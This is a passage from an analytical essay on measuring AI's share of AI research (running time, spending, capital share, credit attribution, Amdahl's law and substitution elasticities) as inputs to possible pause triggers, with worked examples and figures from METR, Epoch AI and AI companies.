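Agents often fail, and their running time includes failed attempts. If every job in the example laboratory took an agent two attempts, its agents would run for 80 years instead of 40. AI's share of running time would rise from 29% to 44%, although the laboratory would have done no more research. Time that agents spend waiting for slow programs to finish could raise the total in the same way.

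Estimates of human-equivalent time can exclude failures if someone can identify them. METR instructed its model to give no credit for work that the user rejected or abandoned, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. But the model tended to count work as successful when a user gave up and closed the session, and it missed cases where a later session undid the work of an earlier one. Public accounts of AI's contributions to AI research are also skewed towards success because, as METR noted in July 2026, reporting favours successes.

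Running agents in parallel multiplies running time even when it adds little to the result. A researcher might set five agents to work on the same bug and keep the first fix that passes the tests. All five would count towards running time, although a person would have fixed the bug only once. Parallel agents can be a real gain if they work on different problems. The METR employee with the highest time savings factor averaged more than two agents at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR could not tell how much of this was real productivity, because people may fill the extra capacity with less valuable tasks.

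Verbose code inflates any count of lines. If AI and people each built half of a program's features, but AI used twice as many lines per feature, AI would have written two-thirds of the code. Duplicated functions and unnecessary tests also inflate the count, and AI's share would fall if models learned to write more concisely. Line counts are also a weak measure of the amount of work. For one METR employee, the number of lines added and deleted each day explained only about 46% of the variation in how long the day's tasks would have taken without AI.

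Work that nobody would have paid a person to do, like Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, inflates the human-equivalent count. METR calls these time-consuming, low-value jobs "Cadillac tasks". It reviewed eight sets of code changes by one employee and found that about three and a half would not have existed without AI. Those made up roughly 47% of the estimated human time.

However, extra work can also raise output. The example laboratory's extra 320 person-years of AI work let it produce five times as much. If the agents had spent that time on dashboards and documentation instead, the laboratory's output would not have changed, but AI's share of the hours would still have been 80%.

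## Share of research spending

A company has a reason to stop paying for AI work that isn't worth its price, so money should be harder to inflate than hours or lines of code. Spending share is the fraction of the cost of research labour that goes to AI:

spending share = cost of AI labour ÷ (cost of AI labour + pay of human researchers)

In the example laboratory, AI does 400 person-years of work a year at $20,000 each, which comes to $8 million. The 100 researchers cost $100 million. AI's share of spending is 8 ÷ 108, or 7.4%, although it does 80% of the work measured in human-equivalent time. If a pause trigger were set at half of spending, AI's share would be far below it.

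Like the share of hours, the share of spending would be the same if the laboratory had laid off 80 people and kept its output at the old level, spending $1.6 million on AI and $20 million on people.

### What the computing power is for

AI labour runs on the same kinds of chips as the rest of an AI company's work, and a single bill may cover all of it. Some of those chips run agents that write code, watch over experiments and do other research work, and only this use counts as AI labour. Other chips run the experiments, such as training two small models on different data to see which does better, or train the final model that the company releases. A laboratory with no AI agents would still have to pay for experiments and training.

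Final training runs are the best-known cost of AI research, but a fairly small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. These are rough estimates, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

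Some uses are hard to classify. A model that writes synthetic training data may be doing a job that people used to do for pay, or the data may simply be a step in training. When researchers put an agent through a benchmark, they are studying the agent rather than using it to do research, but its activity could look much like research work in the logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could tag each job as it reaches a company's machines, but someone would still have to decide how to classify borderline cases.

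### Why cheaper AI can lower its share

Suppose the price of AI labour falls by a factor of 13. The example laboratory's AI bill drops from $8 million to about $600,000, and AI's share of spending drops from 7.4% to 0.6%. AI still does 400 person-years of work, and output is still five times what it was before AI. A trigger set at 5% would have fired before the price cut but not after.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* summarises the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow growth take up more of it. When food becomes thirteen times cheaper, people don't eat thirteen times as much, so they spend a larger share of their income on other things. Economists call this cost disease. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", which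 in the example laboratory means choosing questions and judging results.

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between AI's work and people's work. If the price of AI falls to a thirteenth of its earlier level relative to human pay, the laboratory uses 13^σ times as much AI per person, so the ratio of AI spending to human pay is multiplied by 13^σ ÷ 13. That ratio starts at 0.08 in the example laboratory.

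| σ between AI's work and people's work | AI's spending share after the price falls thirteenfold |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions, as in the example laboratory) | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 51% |

Cheaper AI should therefore lower the share if AI's work and people's work are complements, but it raises the share if they are good substitutes.

AI's share rises when it takes over new tasks, because money that used to pay people then pays for AI. The two effects can offset each other. In economist Joseph Zeira's early model of automation, capital's share of income grows as machines take over more tasks. But *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that capital's share was fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation. AI's share of research spending could also stay flat while AI took over more and more tasks.

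Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that efficiency gains were making computing power much cheaper, but that use was growing faster than costs were falling, so total spending kept rising.

A rule could remove the effect of falling prices by valuing AI's work at a fixed price, much as statisticians adjust economic growth for inflation. At the original $20,000 per person-year, the example laboratory's share would stay at 7.4% however cheap AI became. But the share would then depend on the price chosen. If the rule valued AI's work at the $1 million a researcher costs, the share would be 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, which is the hour share by human-equivalent time.

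### What a cost share reveals

If a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of inputs that will produce its research, each input's share of total cost equals the percentage by which total cost falls when that input gets 1% cheaper. The shares of tasks and hours do not have this property.

The reasoning is short. Suppose AI becomes 1% cheaper and the example laboratory changes nothing else. It saves 1% of its $8 million AI bill, or $80,000, which is 0.074% of its $108 million total. A laboratory with more flexible methods might hope to save more by replacing some people with the cheaper AI. But it was already using the cheapest mix, so before the price change a small swap would have saved nothing (otherwise the laboratory would have made it). Now the swap saves about 1% of the small amount of work that moves from people to AI, which is too little to matter. For a small price change, then:

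percentage fall in total cost ÷ percentage fall in AI's price = AI's share of total cost

Textbooks derive this from Shephard's lemma. If doubling every input would double the research, the same share also gives how much more research a fixed budget can buy when AI gets cheaper. A 1% fall in the price of AI would yield about 0.074% more research. A later section uses this to work out when AI progress could become self-reinforcing.

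The low share in the example laboratory therefore indicates how little the laboratory could still save from cheaper AI. Even free AI would cut its costs by only 7.4%, because people still do all the choosing and judging. But the share is a poor measure of how much AI has already helped, because the rule holds only for small changes, and going from no AI to AI that does most of the work is a very large one. Without AI, the same output would take 500 researchers and cost $500 million instead of $108 million.

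This measure also assumes that the price of AI reflects what AI's work costs the laboratory. An AI company supplies its own models, so its researchers may not be charged for using agents and may use them for work worth far less than the chip time it takes. The price that outside customers pay is a poor substitute for an internal price because it includes a profit margin. Epoch AI estimated the gross margin on OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 30%, which would put the cost of running it at about 70% of what customers paid. Even that figure may be too low if the company could have used the same chips for a valuable experiment.

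Scarce computing power makes the price of AI labour even harder to determine. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. If the example laboratory had to pay twice as much for its agents, their share of spending would rise from 7.4% to 13.8% even if they did the same work. If the laboratory could not get more chips at any price, extra AI labour might be worth much more to it than the price of its current agents suggests.

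Pay can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the laboratory would pay $2 million for another good judge of research questions but cannot find one. Its researchers are then worth more than their $1 million salaries, and valuing them at $2 million each would make AI's share 3.8%.

Companies may also be far from the cheapest mix while they are still learning what AI is good for. According to R&D World, Uber apparently spent a year's AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month. Both the overspending and the cap suggest that Uber had not worked out what AI was worth to it.

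### OpenAI's spending on agents

OpenAI's September account of its research gives enough detail for a rough estimate. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI does not give its researchers' pay, so the table shows the estimate under three assumptions about pay.

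| Assumed cost of a researcher per year | AI's share at the median | AI's share at the 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | 23% | 78% |
| $1 million | 13% | 64% |
| $2 million | 7% | 47% |

If AI cost OpenAI only 70% of the list price, the shares in the middle row would fall to about 10% and 55%.

AI's share of spending across the whole research organisation depends on average use, which heavy users push well above the median. According to the two published figures, a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 of AI a day and another 40% used at least $600, so the average was at least $940 even if everyone else used nothing. At list prices, and with pay of $1 million per researcher, AI's share of spending was at least 19%. Its share of running time in the same month was 76%.

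AI's share of spending was also rising quickly. In late March the median researcher used only $14 of AI a day, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If researchers were paid $1 million a year, AI would account for half of spending once the average researcher used $4,000 of it a day. At the same rate of growth, an average of $940 a day would reach that level in a little over two months.

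A company can also change this number by changing its prices. If OpenAI halved its prices, the measured share at the median would fall from 13% to 7%. Price cuts are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new models, together with contract discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, as Nolan noted. An auditor would do better to use the cost of the chips, if the company disclosed it.

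### The capital share as a substitute

Chan and colleagues propose tracking a broader number, the capital share of AI research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ all research and development costs

This measure is attractive mainly because companies could calculate it now. They already record research spending for budgets and taxes, and separating computing costs from pay is ordinary accounting. Chan and colleagues expect the share to rise as AI takes over work from people. They consider it promising for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as an industry-wide total.

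But the capital share includes the chips used for experiments and final training. Suppose that before AI took over any work, the example laboratory spent $60 million a year on chips for experiments and $40 million on its final training run. AI then lets it run five times as many experiments, each using as much computing power as before.

| Cost per year | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
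| Researchers' pay | $100 million | $100 million |
| AI agents | $0 | $8 million |
| Chips for experiments | $60 million | $300 million |
| Final training run | $40 million | $40 million |
| Capital share | 50% | 78% |

The capital share rises, but nearly all of the increase comes from spending on experiments, and the agents account for less than 2% of total costs. A laboratory with no agents would also reach a capital share of 78% if it kept its old experiments and spent $288 million on its final training run instead of $40 million. A trigger based on the capital share would therefore apply to both laboratories or to neither.

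Figures Epoch AI collected for three companies in 2025 show a similar problem. The last column gives research computing costs as a share of research computing and staff costs combined.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Staff | Approximate capital share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion (includes other costs) | 59% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
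| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |

The staff costs cover each whole company, so the share for research alone would probably be higher. Anthropic's figures come from press reports and are less certain. Differences in the last column more likely reflect what the companies pay people and how much they spend on experiments and training than how much of their research they have automated. If the column measured automation, MiniMax would have automated more of its research than Anthropic, whose staff were already using Claude in more than half of their work.

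Computing power was also becoming more important to AI research long before AI could do any of that research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) argued that deep learning, the method behind today's models, makes research more capital-intensive. It cited evidence that the computing power used to train milestone models had doubled about every six months since deep learning took hold.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that larger training runs, changes in chip prices and waste can all move the capital share. They suggest reading it alongside a breakdown of how a company uses its chips, including how much computing power goes to its own agents and how much to serving customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be getting bigger. If a growing part goes to its own agents, automation is a better explanation.

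That breakdown would probably show that AI labour is still a small part of the total. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an invented number) and each used $940 of AI per working day, their agents would cost $470 million a year. That is about 2.5% of the budget, so agent use could double without visibly changing the capital share.

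The measure is also least sensitive to automation when a warning is most needed. If pay is only 5% of a laboratory's research costs, its capital share can rise by at most five percentage points, even if AI takes over all the remaining human work. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. The narrower spending share would at least jump to 100% once the laboratory stopped paying people for research, but that warning would come late.

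A stricter measure, the network-adjusted capital share, is the part of each dollar that ultimately goes to capital rather than labour, all the way down the supply chain. It counts as labour, for example, the part of a laboratory's spending on chips that goes to the people who design them, make them and run the data centres. At 100%, a process could sustain itself without human work anywhere. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks both the ordinary and network-adjusted shares for the wider economy. In July 2026, it classed the rise in the ordinary capital share as strong evidence of an economic transformation, but the network-adjusted share for electronics was flat or falling slightly.

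## Share of contribution to results

Contribution share is the fraction of research results credited to AI under a stated rule of attribution. Tasks, hours and spending are inputs to research, but the danger that a pause trigger guards against comes from research results, such as a training method that needs half the computing power.

The definition needs a rule for dividing credit because people and AI produce most results together. For example, a person picks a question, an agent runs the experiments, and the person notices something odd in the data. Even a complete record of the project would not show what fraction of the finding to credit to the agent. AI's contribution share in the example laboratory is 80%, 40% or 0%, depending on the rule.

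### What would be lost without AI

The simplest rule compares output with and without AI:

removal share = (output with AI − output without AI) ÷ output with AI

The example laboratory produces 5 units of output with AI. Without it, the 100 people would go back to doing everything themselves and produce 1, so AI's removal share is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. People's removal share is 100%, because AI cannot choose questions or judge results and would produce nothing alone. The two shares add up to 180% because four of the five units need both AI and people, and this method counts those four in full for each.

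AI's removal share, the fraction of results a laboratory would lose without AI, restates the speedup (a fivefold speedup gives 1 − 1/5 = 80%). It also depends on how long the laboratory has to adjust. If AI disappeared overnight and everyone kept choosing what to work on and judging the results, nobody would write any code and the loss would be 100%. The loss would fall to 80% only once people had returned to their old jobs, assuming they still remembered how to do them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but that is a share of the speedup and not of all the company's results.

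A trigger based on AI's removal share, the fraction of output that would be lost without AI, could miss the point at which AI can do research without people. Suppose AI learned to choose and judge as well as people do, while a shortage of chips kept output at five times what people could produce alone. Removing AI would still reduce output by 80%, but the loss from removing people would fall from 100% to zero. A regulator would therefore need to ask for both figures.

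### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit into shares that always add up to 100%. If contributors join a project one at a time, each can be credited with the output it adds on arrival. This credit depends on the order of arrival, so a contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order, or just two orders if there are two contributors.

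| Order of joining | AI adds | People add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, then people | 0 | 5 |
| People, then AI | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |
| Share of output | 40% | 60% |

A contributor that never adds anything gets no credit, and two that always add the same amount get equal credit. These properties make sense for dividing a payment among partners, but for a pause trigger it is hard to decide what counts as a contributor. The laboratory could treat its coding AI and its experiment AI as separate contributors. Its people would produce 2 with only the coding AI and about 1.4 with only the experiment AI. It could also list its chips as a contributor, since neither people nor AI can do this research without them.

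| Contributors on the list | AI's total share |
| --- | --- |
| People, AI | 40% |
| People, coding AI, experiment AI | 49% |
| People, AI, chips | 27% |

The laboratory's work and output are the same in every row. A rule would have to fix the list in advance, much as a rule based on task share has to fix the list of tasks.

The calculation also needs the output of combinations of contributors that nobody has observed. The example assumes that the laboratory's AI produces nothing alone, but a real company would have to guess what its agents would achieve without people, or run the experiment. With ten contributors, it would have to estimate the output of more than a thousand combinations.

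### What a little more AI would add

Companies usually decide how much more of something to buy rather than whether to do without it. A marginal rule therefore measures the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more AI and the same staff. Economists call this the output elasticity of AI labour, and the section on self-acceleration uses it again. In the example laboratory, this elasticity is zero because choosing and judging are the bottleneck. A trigger based on it would not fire, even though AI has raised output fivefold.

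But 1% *less* AI would reduce the laboratory's output by 0.8%, because people would have to spend some time coding again. So AI's marginal share is 0% for a small increase in AI and 80% for a small decrease. For people, the shares are 20% and 100%. Any division that gives AI between 0% and 80% of the credit, and people the rest, is consistent with how output responds to small changes.

This ambiguity arises because AI and people depend on each other to produce results. If a safe opens only when someone turns two keys together, each key is necessary and a second copy of either is useless, so there is no fact about which key contributed more. If AI and people could replace each other more smoothly, the two marginal figures would be equal and the share would be unique. It would still measure only the contribution of the next small amount of AI, not everything AI has contributed so far.

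Prices can be used to choose one way of dividing credit for the results. Measured by spending, AI's share is 7.4%, which lies between 0% and 80%. But if AI labour cost ten times as much, AI's share would be 44%, even though the laboratory would work in exactly the same way.

### Why agents' improvements do not add up

Some research avoids the problem of dividing joint work by looking at what agents achieve alone, and asking how much human effort would have produced the same improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of possible improvements that nobody has yet found is then

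improvements left = λe^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements within AI's reach, x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on agents and on people, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which each finds improvements. Spending on either reduces the first term, which covers the easy improvements, but only spending on people reduces the second.

Suppose there are 100 improvements to find, and AI agents working alone would find 60 of them. People working alone would find half of those 60 and half of the other 40, for a total of 50. Together they find all 60 and 20 of the other 40, for a total of 80. Removing AI would lose 30 of these and removing people would lose 20, so AI's removal share is 38% and people's is 25%. The shares add up to much less than 100%, whereas in the example laboratory they added up to 180%. The removal rule counts results that need both contributors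 twice, and gives no credit for results that either could have produced alone.

A second agent of the same kind would add nothing to the 80, because the first has already taken everything within reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a professional could in one week, but that a second run would not add another week's worth. (Elsewhere in the article they put the improvement at about a month's work, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.) If 50 agents each did a week's worth of work on the same algorithm, their human-equivalent time would total about a person-year, but the algorithm might improve by only one week's worth.

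Their argument implies that each new model brings a burst of improvements, after which progress returns to the human pace. In practice they expect progress to look smoother, because companies release models often and human discoveries make new easy improvements possible. The argument leaves out the help that AI gives to people, and it does not rule out self-acceleration. If enough improvements are only slightly too hard for current agents, each generation could find the ones needed to build a more capable generation.

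In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer and a co-author take the one-week estimate to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model doesn't establish this. It defines an easy improvement as any that an agent can find, so it doesn't explain why agents can't find the others.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to measure this limit in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon on a research problem is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

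METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To find out what progress costs when people do the work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records and used an AI model to estimate how many hours of work went into every record. METR's estimate was about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

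It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including chip costs, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. Its $3,300 horizon would pay for 22 hours of human work, less than the week that Cunningham and Shetty suggested. METR valued all the human labour in the contest's history at about $250,000.

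The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost may well be above $2,500. One interviewee spent about 500 hours in a year thinking about and discussing ideas, and METR's figure leaves out that time. It averages about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the two contestants reported spending on an average record.

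The agents' credit would also be lower if it counted only changes worth accepting. The contest's maintainer thought such changes produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the exact target. But the starting record already included some improvements by agents, which left fewer easy ones to find. METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't show how much a person could achieve with an agent's help. The contest covers only one small part of AI research, with a single score that anyone can check in minutes.

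Newer models have made more progress. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. These agents started far behind the record, so they could make progress by rediscovering what people had already found, whereas METR's agents had to improve on a recent record. Prime Intellect reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that almost every model found the same winning ideas, which fits the claim that repeated runs add little.

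### Breakthroughs and publicised successes

If a few results account for most of the value, AI's share of contribution can depend on who produced one of them. Suppose the example laboratory made 100 improvements in a year, 90 of them by AI, and one was worth as much as the other 99 combined, which were equal in value. AI's share by value would be 95% if AI made the big one, which is above a 50% threshold, and 45% if a person did, which is below it.

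The speedrun measures only how much an idea helps within the contest, so it is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. By METR's classification, fairly routine changes made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5. But one contestant's new training method, Muon, which cut the time by 21% in October 2024, has since been used to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A regulator dividing up the credit in 2024 would not have known about this later use.

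People may still supply most of the ideas that set the direction of research. METR reported in a November 2026 update that it had asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This was one task scored by one organisation, but designing tests is closer to setting a research direction than making a training script faster is.

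Public accounts favour successes, which also distorts estimates of contribution share. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, but that figure doesn't show how many other problems it failed on. The researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a fuller account of an experiment in March 2026. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. Even successes can be hard to attribute. Four of the speedrun's first 77 records credit an AI system, but each of the four also credits a person, and the records don't show how closely that person directed the work.

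An agent may also succeed by remembering someone else's idea. When METR started some runs from a speedrun record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one that a contestant had found soon after that record. METR left these runs out of its results. Anyone who compared only the training times before and after would have credited AI with work people had published more than a year earlier.

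## Amdahl's law: why a large automated share can give a small speedup

AI has taken over 80% of the example laboratory's old work, but output cannot rise more than fivefold while people do all the choosing and judging. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic gives the largest speedup that automating a given share of research can produce.

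### The formula

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a fraction f of it run s times as fast. That part now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job speeds up by

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if s is enormous, the rest of the job still takes 1 − f of the original time, so the speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

| Fraction sped up (f) | Speedup if s = 10 | Limit as s grows |
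| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Making half of a job instantaneous only doubles its speed. The maximum speedup is 50-fold when 98% of the job is automated and 100-fold when 99% is, so an auditor who misjudged a share this close to 100% by one percentage point could misjudge the maximum speedup by a factor of two.

The speedup can also be far below the limit. If people spend most of the time they save on specifying and checking AI's work, s might be only 1.2, and automating 80% of the job would make it 15% faster. If every ten hours of work that AI takes over requires one hour of human supervision, s can't exceed 10, however fast the agents are.

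In this formula, f is a share of the time the job took *before* the speedup. For AI research, that means the task share on a frozen list, weighted by the hours people used to spend on each task. Other measures can give a limit that is too low. In the example laboratory, AI's 7.4% share of spending would imply a limit of 1.08, and its 29% share of running time a limit of 1.4, although output has already risen fivefold. Inflated counts give a limit that is too high. If the agents did another 2,000 person-years of clean-up that nobody needed, AI's share of human-equivalent time would be 96%, implying a limit of 25. So neither OpenAI's 76% of running time nor Anthropic's 80% of merged code can be used as f.

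The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that computers could advance only by combining many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that many processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. His paper contains no equations, but the formula gives similar limits of 5 if housekeeping takes 20% of the time and 7.5 if it takes 13%.

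### One project and the whole laboratory

"Speedup" can mean that each project finishes sooner or that the laboratory finishes more projects a year. Suppose a project used to take one researcher in the example laboratory 100 weeks: 50 of coding, 30 of experiments, and 20 of choosing and judging. If an agent ten times as fast as a person takes over the coding and experiments, they take 5 weeks and 3 weeks. The choosing and judging still take 20, so the project finishes in 28 weeks, about 3.6 times as fast as before.

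But during the 8 weeks when the agent is working, the researcher can do the choosing and judging for other projects. Each project takes 20 weeks of a researcher's time instead of 100, so total output is five times what it was. Faster agents would shorten each project towards 20 weeks but leave total output unchanged.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, drew a similar distinction for computers. At Sandia National Laboratories, a team ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. The part that had to run in sequence took 0.4–0.8% of the time, so Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200. The team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. It had made the simulations larger, as people usually do when they get a faster machine, and most of the added work could run in parallel. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long one processor would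 have needed for the larger job:

scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

Here N is the number of processors, and s′ and p′ are the shares of running time that the parallel machine spends on sequential and parallel work.

The fivefold figure for the example laboratory is closer to Gustafson's measure, because the laboratory uses its extra capacity to do more research in the same year. It measures research output, but the feedback loop also depends on how soon each result arrives, since a new model cannot help with research until it exists. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He shows that AI capabilities cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero, no matter how large the improvement in each generation. Growth could still be very fast even if the generation time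 did not shrink in this way.

Training is one obstacle to shorter generations, since a run can take three months or more. Suppose a generation takes six months of research followed by three months of training. If the research becomes 3.6 times as fast, the generation shrinks from nine months to 4.7, a speedup of 1.9. Even if the research took no time, the three months of training would limit the speedup to 3. More agents could put more improvements into each generation, but they would not shorten the training run. Developers may be able to get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by making training more efficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions both possibilities and notes that there is no direct evidence of how severe the limit is.

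### When extra AI work can make up for scarce human work

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job cannot replace one another. Research may be more flexible. A laboratory with too few good judges of research questions could test more questions and let the results decide. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses it in a formula for research output:

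output = [f^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour in person-years, and L is the number of people. The formula assumes that people move to the tasks AI cannot do, and it holds as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that nobody has a reason to move back.

In the example laboratory, f is 0.8 and L is 100. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

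output = 1 ÷ (0.64/X + 0.04/100)

With 400 person-years of AI labour, this gives 500, or five times the old output of 100. With 4,000 it gives 1,786, or about 18 times, and with unlimited AI labour it gives 2,500, or 25 times. If σ is 2, the formula becomes

output = (√(0.8X) + √(0.2 × 100))²

which grows without limit as X increases.

| AI labour, person-years per year | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
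| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 18 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 25 | No limit |

The values in the first row are all the same because 400 person-years of AI labour and 100 of human labour match the proportions of the old work. Flexibility matters only once AI labour exceeds 400 person-years.

When σ is below 1, the ceiling on output is

ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

which is Amdahl's limit if σ is 0. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline σ of 0.61, for which the example laboratory's ceiling would be 62. At the top of its range, 0.83, the ceiling would be about 13,000. The baseline comes from a model of automation in the wider economy and is not a measurement of how an AI company does research. Knowing that AI can do 80% of the tasks therefore says very little about the ceiling unless one also knows σ.

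Too little AI labour can also keep the speedup well below the ceiling. In this model, output cannot exceed the total labour of people and AI, so 100 people and 4,000 person-years of AI labour could produce at most 41 times the old output, whatever the value of σ.

On the hardest tasks, more workers may not make up for a lack of ability. Older economic models add all research labour into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this as implausible. In its model, no number of AI copies can do a task that is beyond them, although more work on other tasks can partly compensate for leaving it undone.

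### Computing power for experiments

Chips for experiments can also be the bottleneck. If the example laboratory has only enough chips to run twice as many experiments as before, and nothing can replace experiments, its output will only double, even if AI does all of the work.

Labour might replace some experiments, since researchers could design experiments more carefully, drop unpromising ones, or learn from smaller models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this is possible, using estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 data points each cover one company in one year.

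Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, which gave a baseline σ of 2.58. The second estimate accounts for the growing size of experiments by counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. The price of each such experiment rose faster than pay, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

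| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 data points | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. However, the 0.89 estimate is below 1 rather than above it, which would mean that computing power eventually becomes a bottleneck. It is close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance.

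The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third of what the company used for training, in every company and every year. They took that ratio from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

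Experiments on small models could ease the shortage. If runs a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a laboratory could do a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-off gain, and to keep getting around the bottleneck, AI would have to keep improving at using small experiments to predict what will work in large models.

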